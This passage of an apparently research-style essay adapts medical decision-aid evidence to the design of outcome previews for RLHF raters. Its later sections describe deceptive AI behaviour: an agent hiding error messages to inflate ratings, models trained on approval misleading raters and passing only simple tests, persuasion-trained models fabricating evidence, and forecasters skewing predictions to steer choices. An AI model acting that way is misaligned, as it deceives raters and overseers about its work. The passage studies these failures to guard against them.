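Cochrane's 2024 summary gives no figures on which options people chose, but the 2017 edition does. Stacey and colleagues found that somewhat fewer people chose major elective surgery after using an aid, though the result was borderline (ratio 0.86, interval 0.75 to 1.00). The reduction was clearer (0.84, 0.73 to 0.97) when they excluded a trial of preventive breast removal for women with a high-risk gene, in which the aid increased surgery.

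With decision aids, fewer men chose prostate cancer screening with a prostate-specific antigen (PSA) blood test (ratio 0.88). More people with diabetes started a new medication (ratio 1.65), but this result comes from four trials with 447 people, and none of the trials found a significant effect alone. The aids made no clear difference to most other decisions, including bowel cancer screening and prenatal testing.

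Stacey and colleagues suggest that aids correct overuse and underuse. Patients who overestimate the benefit of an operation become less keen on it once they see the figures, while patients who hadn't known about an option may take it up. These changes can cancel out in the average. In a trial by Miller and colleagues (2005), women at high risk of breast cancer became more interested in a genetic test after using the aid, and women at average risk became less interested. Previews could similarly lower the scores of risky update plans and raise those of careful ones, which would make the ratings more useful even if the average score stayed the same.

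A separate review of PSA screening, *Decision Aids for Prostate Cancer Screening Choice* (Riikonen, Guyatt and colleagues, 2019), examined 19 trials with 12,781 men and found no clear effect on choice. In the 13 trials that recorded whether men were screened, the ratio was 0.95, with an interval from 0.87 to 1.04. The 2017 Cochrane edition found a ratio of 0.88, but the intervals overlap, and a fall of between 2% and 13% would fit both. The two reviews also included different trials. Riikonen and colleagues counted a tool as a decision aid only if it covered the risks of dying, of urinary or bowel symptoms, and of erectile dysfunction.

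They also assessed the 12 aids they could obtain, and many were poor. On average, the aids met 5.6 of ten quality criteria. Only four gave the probability of a true-negative result, in which the test correctly finds no cancer. Only two gave the chance of detecting prostate cancer with and without screening. Such aids seem unlikely to have changed many well-considered decisions, so we can infer little from the result about what a good aid would do.

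Riikonen and colleagues also found a smaller gain in knowledge when it was measured later. In the trials that scored knowledge on a continuous scale, the gain was 16.3 points within a month of using the aid. After more than a month it was 5.5 points, with an interval that included zero. Different trials contributed to the two figures, so forgetting may not explain the whole drop. Forgetting matters less for raters, who give their rating minutes after reading the preview.

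### How researchers measure regret

Most trials use the Decision Regret Scale, which Brehaut developed in 2003. Becerra-Perez, Menear and colleagues (2016), in *More primary care patients regret health decisions if they experienced decisional conflict*, describe how it works. People think back to a decision and say how far they agree with five statements: that it was right, that they regret it, that they would choose the same again, that it did them a lot of harm, and that it was wise. Answers run from 1 for "strongly agree" to 5 for "strongly disagree". Researchers reverse the answers about regret and harm, so that a higher number always means more regret, and then calculate

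$$\text{regret} = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} 25\,(a_i - 1)$$

where *a* is the answer to each statement after any reversal. A patient who is content but never picks the strongest answer gets 2 on every statement and scores 25. Moving one answer by one step changes the score by 5. Cochrane's average difference of 1.2 points therefore amounts to about one patient in four moving one answer by one step.

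*Decisional Regret in Female Oncofertility Decision Making* notes that researchers haven't agreed on how high a regret score must be to matter clinically. Some treat any score above 25 as high.

### Why regret hardly changes

One explanation is that most patients have little regret to begin with. Becerra-Perez and colleagues surveyed 258 patients in Canada two weeks after they had seen a family doctor, in a study that didn't provide decision aids. The mean regret score was 11.7, and 43% of patients scored zero, so no aid could have lowered those patients' scores.

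But regret isn't low everywhere. In *People Living with Chronic Pain Experience a High Prevalence of Decision Regret*, a survey of 1,373 Canadians, the mean regret score was 28.8 and about half scored above 25. Decision aids also don't reliably reduce regret where it is higher. Stacey and colleagues include a trial by Mathers and colleagues (2012) of an aid for people with diabetes deciding whether to start insulin. After six months the mean score was 44.6 in both groups, so the aid didn't reduce regret even though there was plenty of room for it to fall.

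Short follow-up is another possible reason, since some trials ask about regret within weeks, before patients know how the treatment has turned out. The best evidence for this comes from Lam and colleagues (2013), who tested an aid for women choosing between operations for breast cancer. Stacey and colleagues give the mean regret scores at three points after surgery:

| Time after surgery | Decision aid | Usual care |
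|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 21.4 | 23.1 |
| 4 months | 18.8 | 24.4 |
| 10 months | 20.1 | 24.6 |

The differences at four and ten months were statistically significant, and a trial that stopped after one month would not have detected them. At ten months the women with the aid were also less depressed. However, this was the only one of seven trials in the 2017 edition in which an aid clearly reduced regret. The comparison group may also have made the aid look better. According to *Long-Term Effectiveness of a Decision Support App (Pink Journey)*, Lam's usual-care group had no booklet to take home.

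Regret can fall over time. *Patient-Reported Outcomes of Omission of Breast Surgery Following Neoadjuvant Systemic Therapy* followed 31 patients whose breast cancer was treated with drugs and radiotherapy but not surgery. Their median regret score fell from 10 at the start to 0 after six months and stayed there. The study was small and had no comparison group. The cancer hadn't returned in any patient's breast by the time of the report, which may explain the low regret.

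Regret also depends on how things turn out, which an aid can do little to control. *Function drives 1‐year decision regret in radical prostatectomy* followed 419 men for a year after surgery to remove the prostate and found that regret depended mainly on how well their bodies worked afterwards. More than half said that erectile dysfunction was worse than they had expected. *Decision regret after external beam radiotherapy and high dose-rate brachytherapy boost*, a study of 108 men a median of four years after radiotherapy, found more regret among those with worse bowel, urinary and hormonal symptoms. Regret was also higher, by about as much, among men who reported less shared decision-making. These are correlations, and a man with bad symptoms may remember the consultation less favourably.

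A decision aid can improve a patient's health mainly by changing the choice, and it changes few choices, so even a large benefit to those few patients barely moves the group's average. Suppose 50 in 100 patients would have an operation under usual care. With the ratio of 0.86, an aid reduces this to 43. Even if each of the seven who change their minds ends up with 15 points less regret, the group's average falls by only about 1 point, close to what Cochrane found.

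A single trial would have little chance of detecting it. In the survey by Becerra-Perez and colleagues, scores had a standard deviation of about 15. With that much variation, a trial needs roughly 3,500 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 1-point difference, and about 140 for a 5-point difference. Many trials are smaller. Yu, Gong and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Content and Effect of Web-Based Decision Aids*, reviewed seven trials on breast reconstruction with between 26 and 222 women each. They found no difference in regret, but their interval runs from 6 points less to 3 points more.

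Small samples can't explain Cochrane's combined result in the same way, because it includes 3,707 people and its confidence interval excludes an average reduction in regret of much more than 3 points. The most likely explanation is that aids change too few choices to affect average regret, and that luck and side effects determine much of the regret that remains. Low initial regret also contributes in some settings. The evidence that short follow-up explains the result comes mostly from one trial.

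A better decision can also leave people with more regret. Stacey and colleagues include a trial by Légaré and colleagues (2012) of an aid on antibiotics for respiratory infections such as coughs and colds. With the aid, 27% of patients decided on antibiotics, compared with 52% without it. Two weeks later, patients in the aid group had slightly more regret (12.4 against 7.6). If many of the avoided prescriptions were unnecessary, as doctors often say of antibiotics for colds, the aid improved decisions but increased regret. RLHS also measured regret, but just after buyers had learned whether the product met their requirement.

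### Weaknesses in the trials

In 161 of the 209 trials, the Cochrane reviewers couldn't tell whether participants and staff knew who was in which group. It is hard to hide a decision aid from the people using it, and those who know they received something special may report feeling better informed. This is a bigger problem for measures of feelings than for knowledge tests, because expecting to do well doesn't give people the answers. The reviewers judged 34 trials to be at high risk of bias on at least one point. In the 2017 edition of the review, leaving out the trials at high risk hardly changed the results.

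Missing results may be a bigger problem. Only 21 trials contributed to the result on informed values and 22 to the one on regret, each about a tenth of the total. In 100 trials, the reviewers couldn't tell whether researchers had reported every outcome they measured. If researchers were less likely to publish disappointing results, the ratio of 1.75 for informed values is too high. Cochrane says it has only moderate confidence in that result because so few trials contributed to it.

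Usual care is also an easy standard to beat. In one of the prostate trials that Riikonen and colleagues reviewed, the comparison group watched a video about highway safety. A group that learns nothing about the decision will do badly on a test about it, so some of the gain in knowledge shows only that information is better than none. An earlier edition of the Cochrane review, *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2014), also compares detailed aids with simple ones, which is a harder test. Detailed aids beat simple ones by 5.5 points on knowledge in 19 trials, while aids in general beat usual care by 13.3 points.

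That comparison is also one of the few that provide evidence on which part of an aid produces its effects. About 90% of the aids in the 2017 edition gave probabilities, 57% had an explicit exercise for clarifying values and 41% included other people's experiences. A typical trial compares the whole aid with usual care, so its result doesn't show how much each part contributed. Stacey and colleagues removed the trials of detailed against simple aids from their edition to give it a clearer focus, and they call for research on the "essential ingredients". One clue comes from the 2014 edition, which reports that aids improve risk perception when they include probabilities. That is a reason to put figures in a preview, but it doesn't compare different ways of showing them.

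### How far the results apply to raters

The results on knowledge and risk perception should carry over best. Researchers measured both soon after people read the aid, and both depend on whether an ordinary reader can understand and remember a few facts about future outcomes, as a rater reading a preview must. The evidence is still an analogy, because Stacey and colleagues excluded trials in which people made hypothetical choices. A rater comparing two update plans for an imaginary company is more like the people in those trials than like a patient with a herniated disc.

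Raters judge on behalf of others, so a developer can't apply the result on informed values to them until someone specifies whose values count. The medical trials offer a partial parallel because they include some decisions made for children or for relatives too ill to decide. *Relationship between decision regret, anxiety, and depression in surrogate decision-makers* describes a version of the regret scale adapted for such carers. Unlike these carers, a rater usually doesn't know the user or see the outcome, and so has little to regret.

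Raters also make decisions far more often than patients do. Most of the web-based aids that Yu and colleagues reviewed took between 20 and 74 minutes to use, which is reasonable for a decision about breast reconstruction. Cochrane found that using an aid during a consultation added 1.5 minutes. The same delay would add 250 hours over 10,000 comparisons, the number of training pairs for each task in RLHS. A preview has to be much shorter than a decision aid, and nobody knows how much of the gain in knowledge a shorter format would preserve.

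Repetition also changes how people read. A patient usually sees a decision aid once, when the decision is important and new. A rater on the five-hundredth preview of the day may look only at the largest number. Raters who regularly learn the real outcomes may also discover which kinds of preview to distrust, which patients have no chance to do. The medical trials provide no evidence on either possibility.

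A patient can take an aid to a clinician, who may notice that a figure doesn't apply to someone with the patient's age or medical history, whereas raters often work alone. But the rater's task often has a better answer that someone could check. For example, a software update either stops the company's orders or doesn't, so a developer can compare ratings with what happened. Many medical decisions have no best option for everyone, which is why researchers had to measure values and regret.

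The most important difference is that nothing in these trials learns from the patients' choices. The researchers write an aid, give it to patients and record the results. If its wording makes surgery sound a little too attractive, some patients make a worse decision, but their choices don't make the wording more persuasive.

In RLHF, even a small effect of wording on raters' choices can matter. Suppose two update plans are equally good, but raters prefer one 55% of the time because its preview describes stoppages more gently. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the reward model would score the gentler version 0.2 points higher. A shift of five percentage points would be hard to detect in a medical trial of a few hundred people, but training can pick up any consistent lead, so a model that writes its own previews could learn to use the gentler wording.

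Cochrane's finding that decision aids have no unwanted effects can't be extended to previews, because it applies to aids whose text stayed the same while people used them. A preview that passes a trial in March may be worded differently by June if the model that writes it has since been trained on raters' ratings.

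## Producing the forecast so that it cannot be used to steer the rater

A preview can come from the trained model, a separate model, a test run or a person. These sources differ in the information they have about a plan and in their incentive to make the forecast slightly too favorable.

The trained model has the strongest incentive to skew the forecast, because training on ratings rewards it for playing down its own plan's risks. A separate model doesn't have this incentive as long as nobody trains it on the ratings, although a badly chosen accuracy score can create a different one. Training doesn't reward a test run for its result, but the trained model can still affect that result because it writes the scripts that run.

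People who make forecasts can have a stake in the decision. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) gives the example of a company expert who misreports demand for certain products to steer research money to her own division. An administrator who would have to work all night under Plan A might likewise overstate its risks.

### Keeping the argument out of the forecast

RLHS requires that the AI's output not influence the forecast, which is why Liang and colleagues hid the conversation from the world model. A forecast for a software update can't ignore the output, because the output includes the plan, which determines the consequences. A workable version of the condition is that the forecast may depend on what the plan does, but not on its author's arguments for it. The forecaster would get the commands and the schedule, but not the paragraph explaining why the plan is safe.

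Della Penna (2026), in *Beyond Self-Resolution*, bases a theory of paid advice on a similar distinction. Advice should influence the decision, but advisers should not influence the evaluation that sets their pay. In one example, several providers send a company plans for migrating a production system, along with forecasts and claims about their skills. In the simplest design, one language model reads the reports, chooses a provider, judges whether the work succeeded and sets the payments, so a persuasive report can affect every step. Della Penna's alternative first turns each report into a record of claims, cited passages, predicted milestones and dependencies. People can still read the persuasive parts, but these don't count as evidence. Payment then depends on things the provider didn't write, such as hidden tests and later audits.

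Della Penna calls the remaining influence leakage, ε. It measures how far an adviser's own report can shift the probabilities of the evaluation's possible results, once the decision is fixed. A developer can estimate something similar for previews by making a forecast with and without the author's explanation. If the chance of a stoppage falls from 6% to 3% when the explanation mentions that experts have checked the plan, that explanation has a leakage of 0.03. Honest advice remains the adviser's best choice if

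$$\gamma > D + 2L\varepsilon$$

where γ is how much more an honest report earns than a misleading one when there is no leakage, *D* is what the adviser can gain from getting the decision it prefers, and *L* is how much the payment can vary with the evaluation.

If γ is 0.1, *L* is 1 and ε is 0.03, leakage costs up to 0.06, so the adviser still does better by being honest if *D* is below 0.04. If the developer makes all payments ten times larger, γ becomes 1 and leakage costs up to 0.6, which raises the limit on *D* to 0.4. Larger payments can therefore outweigh an adviser's interest in the decision, but they can't make up for leakage. If ε were 0.06, leakage would cost up to 0.12, which is more than the γ of 0.1, and it would still be more than γ after both were multiplied by ten.

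Comparing forecasts with and without an explanation finds only the leaks that the developer thinks to test. Della Penna argues that when an evaluation has many possible results, outside tests can't certify that leakage is small, and that the system's design has to guarantee it. The simplest such design is a forecaster that never receives the explanation. Comments and file names in the scripts can still contain persuasive text, so a program should remove the comments and replace the names. The program can't remove everything, as shown by the agent that hid nationality in the tone of a loan summary.

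A forecast isn't independent of the plan if the same model produces both, even in separate runs. Della Penna points to a 2024 finding by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng that language models used as judges favour their own text, and that this preference is linked to recognising the text as their own. A copy of the trained model might therefore forecast better results for plans in its own style. Having another model rewrite every plan in a standard format could reduce this bias.

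Using the current version of the trained model as the forecaster creates another problem, because every round of training on ratings changes the forecasts as well as the plans. This did not happen in RLHS because Liang and colleagues trained on a fixed set of comparisons with outcomes already simulated. A developer who collects ratings in repeated rounds could freeze the forecaster before the first round. The frozen version will gradually fall behind the model whose plans it forecasts, so the developer should check its accuracy each round. These recommendations follow from the theory, and nobody has tested them with human raters.

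### Raters who see only part of what happened

A forecaster that chooses which outcomes appear can mislead a rater even if each forecast is accurate. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what RLHF teaches a model when raters see only part of the result. In their theory, the rater forms a belief about what happened from what is visible, then rates according to that belief. If *s* is what really happened, *o*(*s*) is what the rater sees of it and *G* is its true value, the value as the rater sees it is

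$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid o(s)) \times G(s')$$

where *B* is the probability that the rater gives to each possible course of events *s′*. RLHF trains the model to make this apparent value as high as possible.

In one of Lang and colleagues' examples, an AI agent installs software and can add a command that hides error messages. If the log shows no sign of the installation, the rater can't tell whether the agent skipped it or tried, failed and hid the error. Suppose half of all attempts succeed, and a successful installation is worth 6, skipping it 0, a failure with a visible error −4 and a failure with a hidden error −5. Suppose also that a rater who sees no message thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure, so values the result at −0.5. With these invented numbers, the agent's options compare as follows.

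| What the agent does | Average value as the rater sees it | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| Installs with errors visible | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Installs with errors hidden | 2.75 | 0.50 |
| Skips the installation | −0.50 | 0.00 |

RLHF would teach the agent to hide errors unless the rater believed that at least 80% of silent logs meant a hidden failure. Lang and colleagues call hiding errors in this way deceptive inflation. The agent's behaviour looks better to the rater than the truly best behaviour does, and it leads the rater to overestimate the results by more on average.

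A rater who is too suspicious causes the opposite failure, overjustification. The model corrects the rater's underestimate of its work, but the work itself suffers. Lang and colleagues compare it to a PhD student who meets with an adviser for an hour a week. The student could explain the past week's work in 15 minutes, but spends the whole hour on it, leaving no time to discuss what to do next. An update agent might similarly spend days producing reassuring test reports while the security hole stays open.

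Lang and colleagues prove that if the behaviour RLHF rewards most isn't truly the best, and the best behaviour looks worse to the rater, then the most rewarded behaviour must show at least one of the two failures. The proof assumes that raters are noisily rational and that what happened fully determines what they see. DPO has the same problem. The problem would disappear if raters knew exactly how the model behaves and reasoned perfectly about the results, but no real rater does.

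A good preview should reduce both failures by showing the rater more of the result. However, the theorem doesn't cover a model that describes its own results. Lang and colleagues mention this case, giving the example of an AI system that manages someone's savings and falsely assures them that the savings are growing, but they don't analyze it. A trained model that writes its own previews is in this position. It can forecast that there won't be an error instead of hiding the error message. The developer should at least settle which outcomes a preview covers before the model writes its plans.

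### Correcting ratings for what raters believed

If the developer knew what raters believed when they gave their ratings, it could correct for mistaken beliefs. Lang and colleagues tried this in four simple simulated settings. Ordinary RLHF never found the best behaviour, while the corrected version found it in three, although the researchers attributed one of these successes to luck.

Their method needs a probability for every possible course of events, which nobody could write down for a real task. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) instead describes beliefs through a limited number of features. In its example, from 2017, raters watching a video thought a simulated robot hand was holding a ball when the hand was only in front of it. A developer who knew about this mistake could count the good rating as approval of holding the ball, rather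 than of what the hand did.

In their theory, a rating is the sum of the features that the rater believes are present, each multiplied by how much the rater likes it. Suppose the preview for Plan A is wrong and leads a rater to expect 2 stoppages and 1 break-in per 100 updates. The rater gives the plan −4. Another plan, with an expected 1 stoppage and 3 break-ins, gets −7. If *r*₁ is the value of a stoppage and *r*₂ that of a break-in, then

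$$2r_1 + r_2 = -4, \qquad r_1 + 3r_2 = -7$$

which gives −1 for a stoppage and −2 for a break-in. The developer later finds that Plan A really causes 6 stoppages and 1 break-in. Its corrected rating is −8, so the other plan was better by the rater's own values.

This works because the two plans have different proportions of stoppages to break-ins. If the second plan had 4 stoppages and 2 break-ins, its rating would be −8 and the developer would learn nothing new from it. Many pairs of values would fit both ratings, and some would lead to bad choices.

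Nobody has a full list of the features that people care about. Lang and Forré show that a richer model can replace the true one under certain conditions. They suggest building it from a large general-purpose AI model, but haven't tested this. Previews would help with part of the problem, because the developer would know which figures each rater saw. But raters don't always believe what they see, so the developer would also have to ask some of them for their own estimates.

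### What training on approval does

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary RLHF makes a model's mistakes harder for people to spot. They trained models to answer questions about long texts and to write programs, then asked raters to judge whether the outputs were correct. Raters had 3 minutes for each answer and 10 for each program, and earned more for correct judgements.

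RLHF raised the share of outputs that people approved by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely improved correctness. After RLHF, raters accepted 47.9% of wrong programs, up from 29.6%. For questions, when the reward came from judgements of similar answers, they accepted 65.1% of wrong answers, up from 41.0%. Raters spent slightly longer on each program than before, so they had not become careless. Models trained on true correctness instead of approval misled people far less.

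The programming result also shows how a test run can fail to catch errors. Raters could run their own tests on the programs. Before RLHF, wrong programs usually failed a rater's first test, but afterwards some passed every test the rater wrote. During training, Wen and colleagues had rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests available, because their raters usually relied on a few simple tests. Training on a dry run that checks only whether an update finishes without an error message could similarly favour plans that fail in other ways. The trained model should therefore not determine which checks the developer runs, and the developer should keep some checks out of training.

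Wen and colleagues also tested a detector for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. It worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but did little better than chance on the RLHF-trained model. Both trained models were small by current standards, with about 7 billion parameters, and the raters judged answers rather than forecasts. The study is still the closest direct evidence of what could happen to previews if the model that writes them is trained on raters' approval.

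Later work has similar findings, including the RLHS team's follow-up on false product claims. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) reports that rewarding models only for changing what a receiver believes made several kinds of misleading persuasion much more common across different models and subjects. The models also fabricated evidence more often. In the main experiment's 1,221 games, the persuading model was supposed to choose from a fixed set of evidence, so the researchers could reliably identify invented items.

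### How an accuracy score can reward a false forecast

The obvious alternative is to train a separate forecaster for accuracy. Suppose, for this example, that Plan A succeeds with probability 0.8 and Plan B with probability 0.05. The rater picks the plan with the higher forecast, the company carries it out, and the developer scores the forecaster by squared error. If a plan succeeds with probability *p* and the forecast is *q*, the expected error is

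$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = p(1-p) + (p-q)^2$$

The last term is zero only when *q* equals *p*, so for a single plan the honest forecast gives the lowest error. But the developer can score only the plan that the company carries out. If the forecaster is honest, the rater chooses Plan A and the expected error is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. If it instead reports 0 for Plan A and 0.05 for Plan B, the rater chooses Plan B and the expected error is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. The forecaster looks more accurate, but the company's chance of success falls from 80% to 5%. The company never carries out Plan A, so nobody discovers that the forecast for it was false.

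Othman and Sandholm described this problem in 2010 for decision markets, in which experts earn money for forecasting the results of each possible action. Their main result, as Hudson (2024) summarises it in *Joint Scoring Rules*, is that with a single forecaster, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike lets the decision maker always identify and take the best action.

A forecaster that only learns to predict past results has no obvious reason to steer raters, but Hudson lists several ways it could happen. For example, a developer might train many forecasters and keep the one with the smallest error on the plans that raters chose. This selects for forecasters that steer raters towards predictable plans, even if the developer never intended it. A model trained on past records might also behave differently once its forecasts affect decisions.

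*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) sets out the standard remedy. The decision maker gives every option some chance of being carried out, then divides the forecaster's score by the chance the chosen option had. The table shows the forecaster's expected error if the company carries out the plan with the higher forecast 90% of the time and the other plan 10% of the time.

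| Rule | Honest forecasts | Reporting 0 for Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Always carry out the plan with the higher forecast | 0.160 | 0.048 |
| Choose at random 90:10, without reweighting | 0.149 | 0.123 |
| Choose at random 90:10, dividing by the chance | 0.208 | 0.848 |

Random choice alone isn't enough here, because the forecaster is penalized for the false report too rarely. Dividing the error on the chosen plan by the chance of choosing that plan corrects this. The expected score is then the sum of the errors on both plans, as if the company had carried out both. Chen and colleagues compare the method to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question per exam. Students neglect the questions that are less likely to be marked, unless those questions count for proportionally more.

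The remedy lowers the company's chance of success, because the company sometimes carries out a plan that it expects to fail. With a 90:10 split, the chance falls from 80% to 72.5%. A 99:1 split reduces this loss to less than one percentage point, but each score for the unlikely plan then counts 100 times, so the developer needs far more data to get a reliable average. Hudson adds that people can't credibly promise to take a terrible action at random. For example, few companies would install an update with a 95% chance of failure to give a forecaster a reason to be honest.

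### Other ways to keep a forecaster honest

In training comparisons, a developer can usually avoid the problem by running both updates on copies of the company's system and scoring both forecasts, whichever plan the rater chooses. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) proposes a more general version, in which experts forecast observable substitutes for the real consequences, so their scores don't depend on the decision. The weakness is that a substitute can differ from the real result. For example, a test copy would reveal a clash with the database but not a break-in, because no attacker would target the copy.

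Testing both options is harder when a user approves an agent's actions in a live system, because the rejected actions never happen. Hudson's solution uses two forecasters and scores each by how much more accurate it is than the other. The decision maker uses the more favourable forecast for each plan. Suppose both forecasters report 0 for Plan A, so Plan B is chosen and neither outscores the other. Either could do better by reporting Plan A's true value of 0.8. Plan A would then be chosen, and the honest forecaster's expected error would be 0.16 against its rival's 0.8, a lead of 0.64. A forecaster that exaggerates by reporting 0.99 for Plan B gets that plan chosen but then loses to an honest rival by 0.88.

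Hudson tested this in a small simulation with eight possible actions and eight outcomes. Models trained with the competitive score became more accurate for all actions, while models trained without it became more accurate for the chosen action but less accurate overall, and the decision maker did worse. The theory assumes that both forecasters have the same information, and no one seems to have tried the method with human raters. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, suggests a related method in which two copies of a model compete by pointing out flaws in each other's outputs to a human judge. Applied to previews, this could alert a rater to a missing outcome, which a score for accuracy on the displayed outcomes can't do.

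Chen and colleagues also consider asking a single expert to recommend an action in return for a share of the profit. The decision maker does not have to choose at random, because the expert earns most when the decision maker does best. This scheme suits RLHF poorly because the developer would need a measure of how good each outcome is, which the ratings are supposed to provide, and because a recommendation would replace the judgement that the developer wants from the rater.

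None of these scores deals fully with a trained model that forecasts the results of its own plan, because the model also gains from approval. Suppose it wrote Plan B and gets a reward of 1 if the rater picks it. To beat Plan A, it must forecast more than 0.8, say 0.81, which gives an expected squared error of about 0.63. The false forecast therefore increases the model's total reward unless the developer multiplies the penalty for error by at least 1.6. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* instead uses scoring rules that compensate experts for their interest in the decision. Here, the model would get the same total reward whichever plan wins, but it could then no longer learn from the ratings to write better plans. This is a strong reason to leave forecasting to a separate model.

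### What medicine's safeguards would add

Medicine relies less on scoring than on openness and outside checks. For example, the IPDAS rules cover disclosing funding and citing evidence, and Washington State certifies decision aids. Nobody has tested whether similar rules would improve AI ratings, so the argument for using them in previews is by analogy with medicine.

A preview's equivalent of a funding statement would name the forecaster, the organisation that runs it and what its training rewarded. Such a statement reveals a conflict of interest but doesn't remove it. A rater who learns that the forecaster was rewarded for approvals still can't tell whether "6 in 100" should be 8 or 20. The information is more useful to the developer or an outside auditor, who can replace the forecaster. If a forecaster with no stake is available, the developer should use it instead of just declaring the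 conflict.

Citing evidence would mean linking "6 in 100" to particular records, such as past updates on similar systems, with their dates and software versions. One way to enforce this, suggested by the persuasion games, is to let the forecaster cite only records from a fixed collection, so that a program can check that each record exists and contains the stated figure. This would catch invented evidence, but not a misleading selection of real evidence. Wen and colleagues found that even raters who checked against the text had difficulty judging answers supported by selected passages.

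An independent certifier could check things a rater can't see, such as whether the author's explanation changes the forecast and whether anyone has trained the forecaster on ratings. Many prostate screening aids are of poor quality, which suggests that publishing standards may achieve little if nobody checks whether aids meet them. A certificate for a preview would have to apply to one version of the forecaster, its instructions and its list of outcomes, and expire when the developer changes any of them.

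## Choosing which options and outcomes to show

Once a developer has found a forecaster with no stake in the rating, they must decide what it should forecast. In medicine, the rule is that decision aids should be balanced. *Balancing the presentation of information and options in patient decision aids* (Abhyankar, Volk and colleagues, 2013) combines definitions of balance from 12 articles. By the combined definition, a balanced aid covers all the relevant options and every aspect of each one, and it gives good and bad features equal weight in both content and format. The evidence for this rule comes from patients, so applying it to raters is an analogy.

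### Listing every option, including doing nothing

The company could also keep the old version instead of choosing Plan A or B, and Abhyankar and colleagues count "doing nothing" as an option that an aid may need to include. A "no update" column in the preview gives the rater a baseline for judging the other figures. Three break-ins in 100 under Plan B would be a good result if the figure without an update were 20, but a poor one if it were also 3.

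The option of doing nothing also matters for training. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two plans' scores. If both plans are worse than not updating the computers, a rater who picks the better one trains the reward model to score it above the other, but not to score both below doing nothing. The developer can fix this by sometimes asking raters to choose between a plan and not updating the computers.

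"Doing nothing" can cover several options. Gheondea-Eladi (2019), in *Patient decision aids*, drew 20 approved aids as decision trees and found that 12 did not discuss every branch. Many offered two options where patients had more, and grouped several alternatives under "do not take" or "do not do". Approval prompts for AI agents often have the same fault. A user who dislikes an agent's plan to update all 200 computers tonight may want to wait for the weekend or try ten computers first. If the only buttons are "approve" and "deny", that user may approve the full update because it seems better than no update.

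### How a preview with only true figures can steer the rater

Suppose the company thinks one break-in is as bad as four company-wide stoppages. With the invented figures used so far, Plan A has a total harm of 6 + 4 × 1 = 10 and Plan B has 1 + 4 × 3 = 13, so Plan A is better by 3. Without the row for break-ins, the totals are 6 and 1, and Plan B seems better by 5. In general, leaving out outcome *k* shifts the comparison by

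$$w_k \times \big(p_k(A) - p_k(B)\big)$$

where *w* is the outcome's importance and *p* its frequency under each plan. Here the shift is 4 × (1 − 3) = −8, which is the whole distance between a lead of 5 for Plan B and a lead of 3 for Plan A. Leaving out an outcome that is equally likely under both plans doesn't change which plan is better, however serious the outcome is.

According to Abhyankar and colleagues, people ignore missing information by default, so they may overvalue or undervalue an option.

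Drug companies can legally omit figures on a drug's benefits and harms. Schwartz and Woloshin (2013), in *The Drug Facts Box*, describe an American advertisement for Abilify, an antipsychotic that some patients add to an antidepressant. Neither the advertisement nor its page of small print gave any figures on how well the drug works. The official label of another drug, Zometa, warned that a higher, unapproved dose damages the kidneys, but omitted that deaths in the trials rose from 19% to 33% at that dose.

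Readers can also overlook a serious harm when it is listed among minor ones. The Abilify advertisement listed akathisia, a severe inability to keep still, among side effects such as headache and nausea. In the trials, 25% of patients on the drug had akathisia, compared with 4% on a placebo. *How Communicating Vaccine Benefits and Harms in Fact Boxes Affects Risk Perceptions* cites earlier work in which listing minor side effects next to serious ones made a drug's side effects seem less severe overall. A preview that follows "all orders stop" with four lines about restarts and changed icons could have the same effect, so giving harms equal prominence doesn't mean listing more of them.

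That paper also tested the effect of leaving out the benefits. In its first experiment, 430 Americans read a table about a vaccine against an invented disease. The researchers removed the rows on protection for some readers, expecting them to assume that the vaccine worked perfectly. Instead, these readers rated vaccination as riskier, and were less willing to have it, than people who read that the vaccine was 100% effective. Information about one outcome can evidently change how people judge another. Real vaccines aren't perfect, but people judged an 81% effective vaccine to be about as risky as a perfect one, so leaving out the benefits would probably make a good real vaccine look riskier too.

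### Putting the same outcomes side by side

The usual remedy for uneven treatment of options is a table with a column for each option and a row for each outcome. IPDAS asks for good and bad features to be shown in equal detail. *Person-based co-design of a decision aid template* quotes similar fonts, order and display of statistics as examples of this. A table makes uneven treatment easy to see because missing information leaves an empty cell.

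Patients seem to find such tables fair. Abhyankar and colleagues compared ten studies that asked people whether an aid was balanced. In the six studies of aids with a side-by-side display, between 71% and 96% of people said yes. In the other four, where the aid had no such display or the reviewers couldn't tell, between 16% and 57% did. The aids differed in other ways, so the layout may not explain the whole gap. People may also rate a table as balanced when a row is missing, since a reader who has never heard of an outcome won't notice that it's absent. A developer should have someone who knows the subject check the list, as well as asking raters whether the preview seems fair.

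An important outcome should keep its row even if nobody has a figure for it, with a note that the figure is missing. McDowell, Rebitschek and colleagues (2016), in *A Simple Tool for Communicating the Benefits and Harms of Health Interventions*, include antibiotic resistance in a table on ear infections, with a statement in place of a number. They also suggest looking for missing figures in other sources. For example, trials of tonsil removal reported bleeding poorly, but a national audit of operations had recorded it.

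### Fixing the time span and the group

Every figure in the table needs the same time span and the same reference class, which is the group the figure describes. Trevena and colleagues show how patients can mistake the reference class. When a doctor says that fluoxetine, an antidepressant, carries a 30–50% chance of a sexual problem, the doctor means that 30–50% of patients have one, but some patients think they will have problems in 30% of their own sexual encounters.

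A rater might similarly misread "a stoppage in 6 out of 100" as 6 of every 100 computers, or 12 of the company's 200. The preview should say "out of 100 companies that update this way, 6 have a stoppage within 30 days". It should also give the number of past updates the forecast is based on. In an experiment reported in *Risk communication in tables versus text* (Brick, McDowell and Freeman, 2020), about 8% of the people who left comments wrote about the sample size. Many thought "out of 100" meant that researchers had studied only 100 patients.

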